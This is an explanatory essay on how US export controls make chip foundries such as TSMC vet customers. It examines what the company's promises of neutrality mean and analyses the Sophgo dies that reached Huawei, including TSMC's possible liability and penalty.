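# Foundry neutrality and the policing of chip export controls

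## Contract chipmaking and the reach of US export law

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), is a pure-play foundry, which means it sells no chips of its own design. Many of the chip designers it serves are fabless, meaning they own no factories, and many compete with one another. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all sell processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and rely on TSMC to make them. Each gives TSMC the full layouts of chips that its rivals would like to see.

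Since 2020 the US government has required foundries to help enforce its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces those controls, first barred foundries from supplying certain named customers without a licence. It later required them to vet the designers they work for, watch for signs that a chip is an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI calculations), and report some of their business to the US government. The stated aim is to keep the most capable chips away from China's armed forces and from the AI developers who might serve them.

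### From designer to buyer

Suppose a fabless company designs an AI accelerator. Its engineers produce a design file that describes each layer of the chip as a pattern of shapes. At this stage no physical chip exists, and the designer holds all the information about it: the file, the reasoning behind it, the expected performance and, usually, a list of likely customers.

The designer sends the file to the foundry. The foundry turns the patterns into masks, the stencils through which light prints circuits onto silicon wafers, and some months later it has wafers covered with copies of the chip, called dies. It then holds the design and every physical copy of the chip, but how well it understands them is less certain. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes foundries treat advanced logic chips as controlled AI chips unless shown otherwise. In that rule, BIS (2025) noted that contracts can prohibit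 a foundry from analysing confidential material such as the design file. Even a foundry that is free to study the file may struggle to work out from it how fast the chip will run. The foundry does know the process node without reading the file, because the manufacturing process is its own. The node is the generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors.

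Next, a packaging company (often called an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) cuts the wafer into dies, mounts and connects them, and tests the result. In most leading AI accelerators, high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, is also mounted beside the processor at this stage. TSMC does a lot of advanced packaging itself, but a designer may hire another company, in which case the foundry no longer sees what happens to the dies after they leave its plant. The packaging company has the physical chips and can count the dies and memory stacks that go into each product, though it doesn't need the processor's design.

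This division of labour makes evasion possible because the foundry may not see the finished product. In an example given by BIS, a customer orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number that would oblige the foundry to ask questions, then pays a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the legal performance limit.

The finished chips go to the designer or to a recipient it names, such as a server manufacturer, a cloud company or a distributor. The designer knows this first buyer, but the foundry may know little more than a delivery address. Neither can be sure who the end user is, because the buyer can resell the chips. BIS reports persistent attempts by Chinese and other organisations to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Even a chip's location does not show who is using it, since a data centre can rent computing power to a customer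 in another country.

A foundry can refuse to make a chip, but the designer knows far more about what the chip is for and where it is going. This mismatch causes most of the difficulty in using foundries to enforce export controls.

### Few factories at the leading edge

A foundry's refusal matters more because designers of advanced chips mostly cannot easily go elsewhere. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the pure-play foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 68% at the start of 2025. Samsung's foundry business had 6% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, 5%.

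These percentages depend on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73% for the same period. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected only 44% for 2026, because the research firm IDC uses a wider definition that includes packaging companies and manufacturers that make chips they design themselves. The lower figure is reasonable for chip manufacturing as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the choices available to someone who needs an AI accelerator made.

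Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, compete at the 2-nanometre node. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, but these were their own processors. A manufacturer at this level needs a factory that costs many billions of dollars and a good yield, the proportion of dies on a wafer that work. Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung still has to improve its 2-nanometre yield to win advanced orders. TrendForce found that demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. A designer whom TSMC turns away may therefore have no practical way to make its product.

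### Why US law applies in Taiwan

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A product is "subject to the EAR" if the United States claims jurisdiction over it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that jurisdiction alone does not create a need for a licence. Other parts of the regulations determine whether one is required, based on what the product is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

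US export law clearly covers goods shipped from the United States and American goods that a foreign owner resells. It can also cover foreign products that contain American parts; for most destinations, it does so once controlled US content exceeds 25% of the product's value. Jurisdiction is less obvious for a die made in a Taiwanese factory, because it may contain no American parts.

Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It is also subject to the EAR if it is made in a plant that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, or in a plant with a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one etching or inspection machine can be enough. The machine can come from outside the United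 States, as long as it was made using specified US technology or software. The part of the rule written for Huawei and similar companies covers even unfinished wafers.

The definition is broad enough to cover nearly every advanced chip in the world. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines that modern factories cannot easily replace, and BIS states that making chips at advanced nodes requires US technology, software and tools. That dependence also makes the US claim of jurisdiction hard to ignore. A foundry that broke the rules would face civil or criminal penalties and risk losing its supply of the machines, spare parts and software it needs to operate. A Taiwanese foundry must also still follow Taiwanese law, and the US regulations explicitly do not excuse anyone from obeying the laws of another country.

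Where the regulations do require a licence, the company that wants to ship, which may be the foundry, applies to BIS for one. BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, under a "presumption of approval" it should expect a licence, and under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI accelerator, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for those chips, but they now had some prospect of getting one.

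### Controls on buyers and controls on products

BIS can attach a licence requirement to an organisation or to a type of product, and for a foundry these are very different burdens.

BIS's main instrument against organisations is the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which suppliers may not send specified goods without a licence. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), the list dates from February 1997, when the concern was weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and an organisation can be listed without having broken an export rule. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which organisations to list. Each entry has its own licence requirement and its own policy for reviewing applications, most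 commonly a presumption of denial.

The list became much more important for foundries in August 2020. According to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, BIS then added a licence requirement for companies marked "footnote 1" on the list, including Huawei. A chip, advanced or not, is subject to the EAR if its production relies on specified kinds of US technology and the foundry knows that a marked company is the purchaser or end user, or that the chip will go into something the company makes or orders. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

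BIS used the same method against designers of AI chips in October 2023. It listed two Chinese companies and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, with a different footnote but a similar effect. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a foundry that makes chips for any of these entities needs a licence to send the chips to them or to anyone acting for them. In contract manufacturing, the "buyer" named in a control is therefore often the company that designed the chips.

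A foundry can comply with this sort of control largely by checking names, without opening a design file, but names are easy to change. Under current practice, a listing does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary or sister company, although BIS treats one that acts as a front for a listed company as a likely violator. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule through 10 January 2027. BIS has also begun to list addresses, so that a licence requirement applies to anyone who trades from them.

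The most important product control here is category 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful data-centre chips and which BIS defines by performance. In October 2022 BIS created the 3A090 category and required a licence to send such chips to China, including chips made abroad with US technology. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it changed the performance limits to cover chips that had stayed below the old ones. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS, 2023). The same rule gave foundries new "red flags", which are warning signs that an exporter must investigate before shipping.

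Geography still matters in a product control, but in a different way from a list of names. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule in force since 19 November 2026 keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. The licence requirement is narrower, covering the groups of countries that BIS singled out in 2023 plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for certain American-owned recipients. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal alert on official guidance issued that May, explains that the requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A product control can thus depend on the customer's nationality too, so in practice the two kinds of control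 partly overlap.

A foundry can screen a customer against the Entity List with a name, an address and some care about who is behind them, but to classify a chip it needs to know the chip's performance, which the designer knows and the foundry may have promised not to look for. This uncertainty can cause harm even when no one is trying to cheat. One commenter on the 2022 controls warned that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" by refusing lawful business. For a designer with no other foundry to turn to, such a refusal can do as much damage as a legal ban. BIS did not accept that the rules were as unclear as the commenter claimed, though it did simplify the calculations.

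A ban on a named customer barely changes the foundry's dealings with its other customers, but product controls potentially involve every designer that orders an advanced chip, including those that no government suspects of anything. Does policing these designers weaken the trust that leads them to hand over their files? TSMC also long stayed politically neutral, serving American and Chinese customers without choosing between their governments. How far has it moved from that position since it stopped supplying Huawei?

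## Four things that foundry neutrality can mean

Both questions depend on what a neutral foundry has promised. TSMC has made four promises in its annual reports and through its executives: it will not compete with its customers, it will keep their designs and plans secret, it will serve all of them on commercial terms, and it will not take sides between governments. "Promise" is a loose word here, since confidentiality is a contractual duty while the remark about not taking sides comes from a magazine interview. A foundry can keep some of these promises and break others, and its customers would notice some breaches much sooner than others.

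### Not competing with customers

Before TSMC opened in 1987, a company that wanted to outsource its chipmaking had to go to a manufacturer that also sold chips of its own. *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry*, a short history of TSMC's founder, describes foundry work at the time as a sideline that these competitors used to fill spare capacity.

Chang gave a more modest reason for staying out of chip design. De Chant (2021) writes in *The Titan of Taiwan* that Taiwan had little expertise in designing or selling complex chips in the mid-1980s, and Chang recalled in 2007 that manufacturing was the only possible strength it had. TSMC has since turned that limitation into a commitment. Its *2025 Annual Report* dates the company's promise never to compete with customers to 1987, and adds that it has never designed, made or marketed a chip under its own name. TSMC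 made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, so almost any chip it sold as its own would probably compete with one of theirs.

If a foundry began competing with a designer it supplied, the designer would be paying for its rival's factories, and the foundry might make its own chips first. Apple was in a similar position with Samsung, which made the processors for the early iPhones while another Samsung division launched Android phones that closely resembled them. According to De Chant, this eroded Apple's trust, even though the two divisions were separate. Apple signed with TSMC in 2013, split production of the iPhone 6 chip between the two manufacturers, and had moved entirely to TSMC by the iPhone 7 in 2016.

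This kind of breach is easy to detect because a competing product has to go on sale. Apple could buy a Samsung phone in a shop, but it could not have told from the phone alone whether Samsung's chip engineers had passed anything on to their colleagues, which is a question of secrecy.

### Keeping designs and plans secret

C.C. Wei, now TSMC's chairman and chief executive, linked the two promises in a speech reported by Digitimes, asking listeners whether they would give their designs to a company that could design chips itself. A foundry with no products of its own has less reason to misuse a customer's design. It could still leak one through carelessness, favour one customer by telling it about another, or give information to a government.

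TSMC therefore makes a separate promise about customer information. It states in the same *2025 Annual Report* that only authorised staff can see each customer's engineering and production data, and that it spent more than NT$1 billion on information security that year. When the US government asked for data on the chip shortage in 2021, TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company would definitely not leak sensitive information, especially about customers (Windows Central, *U.S. government could resort to heavy-handed tactics to force supply chain information*, 2021). Kung Ming-hsin, a Taiwanese minister who sat on TSMC's board, told legislators that confidentiality agreements with customers prevented the company from disclosing sensitive details (Hsu and Wang, *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US*).

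A designer wants to protect more than the design file. A competitor could use order volumes and delivery dates to estimate when a product will launch and how many units the designer expects to sell. TSMC is careful even with customers' names, and its annual report lists the two largest as "Customer A" and "Customer B".

A designer cannot take back a secret once a rival has it, and it may never learn of the leak. De Chant describes hackers who spent more than a year inside the network of a Taiwanese semiconductor company, using malware disguised as a Google Chrome update. Benson Wu, whose security firm investigated, said that Taiwanese companies did not have to disclose such attacks. If a company can overlook a theft from its own computers for a year, its customers have little chance of noticing. A deliberate disclosure by the foundry would be even harder to detect, since there would be no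 intruder to find. A designer might grow suspicious if a rival's chip resembled its own, but the resemblance could have other explanations, since engineers change jobs and often solve the same problem in the same way.

### Serving everyone on commercial terms

TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says the company can work with all chip innovators. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in an October 2025 interview for NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* that TSMC serves all the potential winners because nobody knows which companies will win over the next 10 or 20 years. Wei made a stronger statement to investors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*: capacity was tight, but "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers."

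Wei was talking about existing customers, and none of these statements commits TSMC to accepting every designer or charging them all the same price. A reasonable reading is that the foundry decides on commercial grounds, such as price, volume, payment and technical fit, and applies the same tests to everyone. Chang seems to have had a similar idea around 2010, when Apple reportedly offered to invest in TSMC or pay a large sum to reserve factory space. De Chant writes that Chang declined, preferring to keep the company independent. Accepting would have given one customer a claim on TSMC's factories that the others lacked.

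If a foundry breaks this promise, the designer it turns away may have no other foundry to use. A small or late allocation can do nearly as much damage, because the product may reach the market after its rivals.

Unequal treatment is hard to detect because a foundry keeps each customer's terms confidential. A designer knows its own price and share of capacity, but not what the foundry gave everyone else. Stricter confidentiality therefore makes equal treatment harder to check.

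### Not taking sides between governments

On political neutrality, Mark Liu, about to retire as TSMC's chairman in 2024, told TVBS News in *How TSMC went global?* that "We can't take sides" and that the company starts from the interests of its customers, shareholders and employees. Huang similarly told NPR, "We don't know politics." Chang had been less relaxed in November 2019, when he warned that TSMC would become a battleground for geopolitical strategists once the world was no longer peaceful.

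Liu also recalled that when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, TSMC's leaders decided that the company "absolutely follows rules and regulations." Following the rules is compatible with not taking sides only if the rules are impartial, and export controls are designed to favor the country that writes them.

A designer would lose its manufacturer over a quarrel between governments in which it may have played no part, even if it placed large orders and paid on time. It could easily detect an announced ban, but a quieter refusal would be harder to recognize. In *Caught between US and China, this star chipmaker*, the columnist Tim Culpan predicted in 2019 that TSMC would eventually pick a side through "quiet and subtle decisions" about which work to accept. The foundry might tell a designer it turned away only that its production lines were full, which could also be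 true.

### Intent, treatment and effect

A foundry that favours nobody may still leave some customers much worse off than others. The question of whether such a foundry is neutral resembles an older dispute in political philosophy about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes a state's intention, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects, and one can look for neutrality in any of the three.

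Neutrality of intent requires only that the state does not act in order to help or harm a particular way of life. Patten thinks this is too easy to satisfy. A government might make one church official without believing its doctrine, because the link with a popular religion makes the state look more legitimate. It would have no religious motive, yet few people would call the policy neutral. In the same way, a foundry could sell one designer exclusive use of its best process purely for the money, with no ill will towards the designers it shut out.

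Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave nobody worse off relative to the others. This standard is too strict, since almost every policy fails it. For example, a foundry that raised all its prices by 5% would hurt the designers with the thinnest margins most.

Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which means accommodating everyone equally and accepting that the results will differ. Suppose a town opens its playing field to any team that signs up. Softball players get regular games, while the few cricketers cannot find enough people for a match, even though both groups have the same right to the field. This is closest to what a foundry can sensibly offer when it promises service on commercial terms, which is the same conditions for everyone, including designers who cannot afford them.

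Patten also points out that the reasons for neutrality need not be neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Judging by Huang's account, TSMC's neutrality is of this kind, because serving every potential winner is a good way to make money. TSMC will therefore probably stay neutral as long as that is profitable and legal.

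*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) summarises a more radical objection from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that neutrality is an illusion because helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. For example, officials in Washington could say that TSMC was helping China if it kept supplying Huawei, and officials in Beijing could say that it was helping the United States if it stopped. TSMC had no option that both sides would have recognised as neutral.

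The objection is much weaker against the promises about competition and secrecy, because a foundry can avoid competing with any of its customers and can keep all their secrets. Neutral service is harder to provide, because wafers that go to one designer are not available to another. The objection is strongest against political neutrality, since each government has its own idea of normal trade, and a foundry that takes "the law" as its starting point must still choose which country's law to follow.

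### Four test cases

A foundry that obeys a government's ban on supplying one designer breaks the promise of service to all, because the refusal has nothing to do with price or volume. It can still keep that designer's files secret and avoid selling chips of its own. It remains politically neutral in intent if it would have kept supplying the designer had the law allowed. But the effect is not neutral, because one country's designer has lost its supplier and the designer's rivals have gained. Equal treatment would mean obeying a similar order from the opposing government, but a foundry that relies on American machines has far more reason to fear an order from Washington.

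The ban must also be legally binding. Liu told TVBS News that TSMC strengthened its legal team in 2019 so that it could tell immediately whether a reported restriction was a bluff or a binding law. That year the Financial Times reported that US officials had repeatedly asked Taiwan's government to restrain TSMC's sales to Huawei. Culpan recounts that TSMC's spokeswoman said the United States had not asked the company to stop. A foundry that dropped a customer in response to requests like these would find it much harder to claim that it had not taken sides.

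If the foundry refuses every designer of one nationality, it breaks both the promise of service to all and political neutrality. If it does this by choice, it also lacks neutral intent. If the law requires it, the intent may be innocent, but the foundry still sorts designers by country, which is unequal treatment on its face. Designers refused for their nationality have nothing they can correct, so they are worse off than a single banned firm, which can at least try to persuade the government to remove its name.

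Current US rules do not go that far, and customers headquartered in China still provided 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. But the November 2026 rule moves in that direction. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not a controlled AI chip when the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status. The rule also restricts data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

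A foundry may break its promise of secrecy if it protects every design but tells a government who its customers are. TSMC faced this question in 2021, when the US Commerce Department sent chip companies a voluntary questionnaire about inventories, demand and deliveries. The questionnaire also asked for each company's top customers, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC omits customer data in answers to US chip shortage inquiry*. TSMC submitted three documents and said it had disclosed no "customer-specific information," Caixin Global's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021) reports. The statement, also quoted in *TSMC says it did not release any detailed customer data* (2021), presented withholding such information as part of TSMC's usual commitment to confidentiality. By that standard, a foundry breaks its promise if it gives a government its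 customers' names, even if no rival sees them.

A legal order to disclose would give the foundry a good excuse, but the designer would still lose control of the same information. The foundry may also become less politically neutral if only one government receives the list, because that government could use it against designers from a rival country. If the contract permits such reports, the foundry has not technically broken its agreement, though a designer with no other foundry to use can hardly refuse the clause.

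The hardest case is a foundry that serves everyone but gives scarce capacity to its largest buyers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls TSMC a "kingmaker" among customers competing for 3-nanometre capacity, and finds that AI customers are getting clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. It projects that AI will take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027. Part of that shift is voluntary, because phone designers are moving to the 2-nanometre node anyway, although SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage is speeding up their move.

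This can be consistent with Wei's statement that TSMC does not play favourites. AI companies may order more, commit earlier or pay more, and a foundry that would accept the same offer from anybody is treating its customers alike. It breaks the promise of service to all if it prefers a large buyer whose offer is no better than a small one's. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening. TSMC's two largest customers supplied 36% of its revenue in 2025, but either policy could produce that figure.

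The effect on the small designer is bad in both cases. A preference for big buyers also has a political effect, since it probably favours American ones: customers with headquarters in North America bring in 75% of TSMC's revenue. It would be odd to call that taking sides, which is a good reason not to judge political neutrality by effects alone.

### Where the policing duties could conflict with the promises

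BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025 under the title *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented their chips' performance and intended use to the companies that made them. The rule requires vetting designers, checking their designs for AI features, and reporting to the US government.

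None of these duties gives a foundry products of its own to sell, so none conflicts with the promise not to compete. Designers can verify that promise most easily. The possible conflicts all involve promises whose breach a designer could easily miss. In the table, "possible" means that complying with the duty could break the promise, depending on how the rule works and how the foundry applies it.

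| Duty | Not competing | Secrecy | Service to all | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting designers | No conflict | No conflict unless the foundry passes on the answers | Possible: the foundry refuses a designer on non-commercial grounds | Possible: one government decides who is acceptable |
| Checking designs | No conflict | Possible: staff study files that the contract tells them to leave alone | Possible: the foundry refuses a chip it cannot classify | Possible: designers from some countries face closer checks |
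| Reporting | No conflict | Possible: a government learns about customers and their orders | Possible: a designer that objects to reports loses access | Possible: only one government receives the reports |

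## What a foundry is expected to know: the Sophgo case

BIS wrote the Foundry Due Diligence Rule because the older controls had failed. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Most or all of them appear to have gone to Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in September 2020. Even if Sophgo lied to TSMC, US officials have to decide how much TSMC should have worked out for itself.

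### From a teardown to a ban

The dies turned up in the Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI accelerator. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a 910B and found a die made by TSMC. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the US government, TechInsights and others later obtained several 910Bs and 910Cs, a newer model with two of the same dies, and every one contained TSMC dies. Outside analysts had at first thought that SMIC made the 910B. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested that the 910B had fewer active cores than its predecessor because SMIC's 7-nanometre process had poor yields or too little capacity.

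TSMC states in its 2024 annual report that it notified US and Taiwanese authorities that October that one type of chip it made for a customer might have reached a restricted company or ended up in such a company's product. It has since answered their requests for information and documents. This was a real change from 2021, when it deliberately gave Washington no customer-specific information, although reporting a suspected violation is easier to justify than filling in a voluntary questionnaire.

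Accounts differ on what prompted the notice. Li, in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, links it to the TechInsights discovery, but also reports that TSMC went to the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor. If the order came first, TSMC's own screening eventually worked, though only after it had shipped a great many dies. Otherwise, an outside laboratory's teardown caught what TSMC had missed.

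By then The Information, a US news site, had reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC replied on 18 October that it had a "robust and comprehensive export system", according to the Taipei Times (2024). It also told the Financial Times that it was not under investigation at the time.

TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any links to Huawei. Huawei said that TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 restrictions took effect. Neither denial explains how the die got into the accelerator. An old stockpile of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made before the ban, would not explain it either. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compares photographs of the two chips and shows that the 910B has a different layout with fewer cores. People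 familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that the die matched the chip Sophgo had ordered.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping chips to China if they were made at 7 nanometres or below and could be used for AI. BIS can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single exporter without first publishing a rule. The order affected far more designers than Sophgo. Even a Chinese company that had never dealt with Huawei could no longer have its AI chips made at TSMC, because of what another company had allegedly done. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, the same month it published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

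### Two to three million dies

The best-known estimate comes from Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, who said that nearly three million chips matched Sophgo's design and had probably ended up with Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a similar figure, more than 2.9 million. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that government officials told the think tank that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei had all of them. That figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with the higher estimates. TSMC knows how many it shipped, but none of these figures comes from the company.

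Even the low estimate of two million dies would be enough for a million 910C accelerators. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% survived packaging, which would leave around 750,000 working units if Huawei had enough high-bandwidth memory for them. By comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20 chips, a model designed for the Chinese market, to China in 2024.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Sophgo bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. The House Select Committee on China (2026) takes its figure from SemiAnalysis in a letter to BIS, so the letter is not a separate estimate. The maximum penalty depends on the value of these purchases.

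### Liability and knowledge

To convict a company of a crime under US export law, prosecutors must show that it broke the rules wilfully. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness, so a company that ships a controlled product without the necessary licence has committed a violation even if it honestly misjudged the product.

The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke gives an example of how far this can go. Exyte, a German company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because distributors for one of its Chinese subsidiaries had passed goods to a listed SMIC company in Beijing. The goods were worth about $2.8 million and belonged to the least sensitive class the regulations cover. Exyte was remote from the distributors, and it had reported the transfers voluntarily.

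Some controls, however, apply only if the exporter knows a particular fact. The control on Huawei applies only if the foundry knows that Huawei is buying or will use the chip. Under the Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes both certainty and an "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. For example, if a designer's engineers kept copying Huawei employees into their emails to the foundry, the foundry could not escape the control by pointing out that nobody had named Huawei as the customer.

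Under published BIS guidance, an exporter may normally rely on what its customer tells it and has no general duty to verify those statements. If a red flag appears, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, the exporter must ask about the use, the user and the destination. If the answers don't settle the matter, it should hold the shipment or consult BIS. The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for. Such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it.

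A foundry's promise not to examine a design file can similarly keep relevant facts from the people who check exports, but it has a different purpose. Designers want the promise because it protects them from their rivals. American customers want it too, so the clause is poor evidence that a foundry was avoiding bad news about a Chinese customer. The foundry's position is weaker once a red flag has appeared, because it then has a duty to ask, and a confidentiality clause does not stop it from asking the designer.

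BIS could therefore build a case against TSMC on the ban on supplying Huawei, which would require showing that TSMC knew about Huawei in this broad sense, or on the product control, which would not require showing anything about Huawei. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, a Reuters report from April 2025, notes that US rules also barred TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. If the chip exceeded the performance limits in force when TSMC shipped it, a false statement from Sophgo about its performance might reduce the penalty but would not remove the violation. The date of each shipment matters because BIS tightened those limits in October 2023, while TSMC was making the dies.

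Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, seems to take a strict view. He testified in July 2026 that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote for the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In Warren's summary, he did not say that the manufacturer had to know the company was a front.

### How a fine could reach $1 billion

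Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The sources based this figure on the rule that a civil penalty can be up to twice the value of the transactions involved. SemiAnalysis estimated that the wafers were worth $500 million, which would put the maximum penalty at $1 billion.

Settlements are often well below the statutory maximum. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 after shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, though the maximum was at least $2.2 billion. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, however, paid the maximum for 56 shipments of chipmaking equipment worth about $126 million. The last column below applies each settlement's ratio of penalty to shipment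 value to $500 million of wafers.

| Company | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as share of value | Same share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | about $136 million |
| Exyte | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% | about $270 million |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |

These comparisons are rough because BIS weighs the facts of each case. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) explains that Applied Materials' equipment went through a Korean subsidiary to SMIC, which is on the Entity List. TSMC's case differs in an important way, because TSMC can argue that it did not know where its dies were going. TSMC also notified the authorities, which would normally help it, but it may earn less credit because someone else's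 teardown prompted the notice.

Officials' statements and recent cases point towards a larger penalty. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" in March 2025, and Kessler had told senators the month before that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern". Kharon, a sanctions and export-risk research firm, describes a surge in early 2026 of BIS penalties over chip-related exports to China, almost all of them involving SMIC. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) describes the settlement that Coastal PVA Technology signed in April, which shows that even unlisted, low-sensitivity goods can lead to a case if the buyer is on the Entity List.

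TSMC could easily afford even the maximum penalty. Its revenue was $122.42 billion in 2025, so $1 billion is about three days' sales. A formal finding that it had broken the rules would probably worry it more, because it depends heavily on American machines and on its customers' confidence that it can keep shipping.

No such finding is public. BIS typically opens a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter. The letter sets out the alleged violations, their value and how BIS would calculate the penalty, and the company has 30 days to respond. In April 2025, Reuters found no public action against TSMC. Some later statements make the matter sound closed. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion. The House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding the company accountable, but its letter cites only the Reuters report about a possible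 fine. By August 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was again calling the penalty "potential". As far as press coverage shows, BIS had announced neither a charge nor a settlement by early December 2026. This does not mean that BIS has cleared TSMC, since the usual five-year time limit for civil penalties runs until 2028 for shipments made in 2023.

### What TSMC could see

TSMC's public defence is that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and how. The wording comes from its annual report, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). Moolenaar, who favours strict controls, partly supports this defence. He wrote in August 2026 that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products, and that before the 2025 rule Chinese companies or their fronts could "simply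 lie" to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its end user. SemiAnalysis describes the purchases as wafers, so another company probably did the packaging. If so, TSMC never saw its dies mounted beside high-bandwidth memory in a Huawei product.

But the statement about visibility applies to what happened after the dies left the factory, and much less to the dies themselves. TSMC knew that it was making them for a Chinese designer at 7 nanometres. It also knew their size, because a foundry needs the dimensions to make masks and lay out a wafer. CSIS gives the area of the 910B die as 665.61 square millimetres, more than three-quarters of the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor is far smaller. A die's size can rule out most of the things a designer might order, but it can't prove that the chip is an AI accelerator, because some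 server processors and network switches are also very large.

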